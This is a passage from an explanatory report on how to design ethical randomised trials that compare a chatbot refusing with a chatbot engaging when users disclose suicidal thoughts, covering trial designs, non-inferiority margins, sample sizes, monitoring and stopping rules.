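The board had incomplete information on a rare outcome, and records of attempts could arrive three months or more after the event, so it did not necessarily make a mistake. Simon and Shortreed concluded that interim checks should include everyone randomised, and that contact between researchers and the monitoring board is essential. Including everyone in a chatbot trial means continuing to count people who close the app or withdraw from the conversation, and getting their permission to do so when they first consent.

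### Designs from lower to higher risk

Simon and Shortreed asked whether they had skipped a step by going from small trials of intensive treatment with motivated volunteers to a trial of a much lighter programme with thousands of people. An evaluator can avoid a similar jump by starting with designs that change less, though ranking designs this way is approximate.

| Design | Use with a chatbot | Main risk |
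|---|---|---|
| Wording change | Everyone gets the same referral, in one of two wordings | One wording discourages people from calling |
| Added help | Everyone gets the current response, and half are also asked what would stop them from calling | The addition frustrates people or delays a call |
| Staggered roll-out | A company introduces a policy it has already chosen to randomly selected users first | A harmful policy reaches everyone before the results arrive |
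| Randomised encouragement | The chatbot invites some users to choose a mode that keeps talking | People choose a mode that is worse for them |
| Full comparison | Chance decides whether the chatbot refuses or engages | Users receive a response they did not choose |

The Dutch trial of tailored messages is close to the first design. The Koko trial and the trial by Simon and colleagues are examples of the second. The Simon trial shows that adding help is not always safe, so risk depends on what the researchers add as well as on the design.

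A staggered roll-out suits a company that has already decided to change its policy. Users who receive the change later serve as the comparison group, and everyone gets it eventually. But if the outcome is suicide attempts within 90 days, the second group must wait at least 90 days, or it will receive the change before the comparison is complete. The company also has to be willing to cancel the change if the first results are bad, which may be difficult after it has announced a launch.

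Randomised encouragement leaves the choice with the user, but it needs many more people. Suppose 20% of users choose the talking mode without an invitation and 50% do with one. If the mode cuts the risk of an attempt by 0.4 percentage points, the invited and uninvited groups would differ by only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 points. Detecting that difference would take about 11 times as many people as a direct comparison. To estimate the effect of the mode, the researchers must also assume that the invitation affects the risk of an attempt only by changing whether people use the mode.

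Only the full comparison directly shows whether a company's chatbot should refuse or engage. An evaluator should attempt it after audits and smaller trials have shown that both versions work as intended and neither causes obvious harm.

### A protocol that could be defended

The following is one possible full comparison of a scripted refusal with engagement with referral. Its numbers are illustrative.

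| Component | Rule |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who agreed in advance and later disclose suicidal ideation without intending to act soon |
| Safety minimum | Crisis services stay on the screen, and the chatbot withholds harmful information and gives emergency instructions when needed |
| Human escalation | Trained staff contact anyone who reports intent to act soon, whichever policy they are on |
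| Main outcome | Suicide attempts within 90 days, from health and death records |
| Oversight | A review board approves the trial, and an independent monitoring board can stop it |
| Margin | Engagement may lead to at most 0.2 percentage points more attempts than refusal |
| Publication | Researchers register the plan in advance and publish the results whatever they are |

The safety minimum and human escalation make the trial more ethical, but when staff protect people from the effects of a bad reply, the two policies will look more alike than they would in ordinary use. The result will apply fully only to a company that also provides this human help, so researchers should report how often staff intervened in each group. If someone starts the trial with a passive wish to be dead and later reports intent, staff should take over, but researchers must keep that person in the analysis.

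The margin belongs to a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether one policy is worse than another by more than an agreed amount. If Δ is the margin, engagement passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for

risk under engagement − risk under refusal

is below Δ. This is a stricter test than finding no significant difference, which a small trial can do simply because it is small. The care management programme in the outpatient trial would have failed with a margin of 20%, because its confidence interval included a 37% increase in self-harm.

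If both policies have a 2% risk, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is approximately

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / Δ².

With a margin of 0.2 percentage points, n is about 77,000, and the margin would allow up to 2,000 more attempts for every million people who disclose suicidal thoughts. A margin of 0.4 points would reduce n to about 19,000 but allow up to 4,000 more attempts per million. People who have experienced suicidal crises should help choose the margin, and the company should not be able to widen it to make the trial cheaper. Accepting any increase in attempts also needs a reason, such as evidence that engagement leads more people to confide in someone.

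When people switch to another chatbot after a refusal, the two groups become more alike, so a harmful policy may pass a non-inferiority test. Researchers should report both the intention-to-treat effect and the per-protocol effect, which is the effect if everyone had stayed on their assigned policy.

If a trial required advance consent and 1% of those who agreed went on to disclose suicidal thoughts during it, about 15 million users would have to agree. That is less than 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so a large company could plausibly recruit that many, but a small one would have to answer a narrower question.

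A large company would also need to enrol people slowly. With a million eligible disclosures a week, it could fill both groups in little more than a day, long before anyone knew whether one policy was harmful. Even at 1,000 people a week, about 26,000 would have joined before the first results arrived, since these require 90 days of follow-up and another three months for records to appear. The trial should therefore pause after the first 4,000 people until their results are in. With about 40 attempts expected in each group, the monitoring board would notice only a large difference at that stage, such as 60 attempts against 40, and would need longer to detect smaller harms.

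At 1,000 people a week, enrolment would take about three years, and no company is likely to keep the same model for that long. The researchers could instead keep the response policies fixed, use the same model in both groups at any time, and repeat the audit before each update. They would then compare the policies within each model version and combine the results. The separate comparisons would also show whether the difference between the policies changes as models improve.

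The stopping rules should treat harm and benefit differently. Simon and colleagues planned interim checks only for harm, partly because in their trial, stopping early for benefit would have protected nobody. In a chatbot trial, stopping early because one policy was much safer would protect future users, so the board should be able to do that, but only on very strong evidence.

A lower threshold makes sense for harm, but the board can't apply an ordinary significance test at every meeting. With five checks at the 5% level, a trial of two equally safe policies would show a significant difference about 14% of the time. The board could instead pause enrolment at a moderate warning sign, check the data, and stop the trial if the sign persists. It should compare attempt rates between groups rather than try to decide whether the chatbot caused each attempt, since about 3,000 attempts would occur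 during the trial even if neither policy had any effect. Staff would still investigate any conversation in which the chatbot gave a dangerous reply.

Independent researchers should hold the data and have a contractual right to publish. Finding no important difference would be valuable, because companies could then choose a policy on other grounds, such as which one people are more willing to use. The company should also tell participants the results and which policy they received.

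### What a trial should not test

No trial should withhold every referral from people who intend to attempt suicide, because no expert in this debate argues that they are safer without being told about human help. Researchers can test whether repeated referrals help by keeping a crisis line number on the screen for everyone and varying how often the chatbot mentions it.

Trials should also not vary access to information about suicide methods, delay human help for people in immediate danger, or have the chatbot encourage secrecy. Researchers can look for these failures with simulated users and study existing records if real users have already been exposed to one. A company that discovers such a failure should fix it for everyone at once, even if leaving some users on the old version would make a better comparison.
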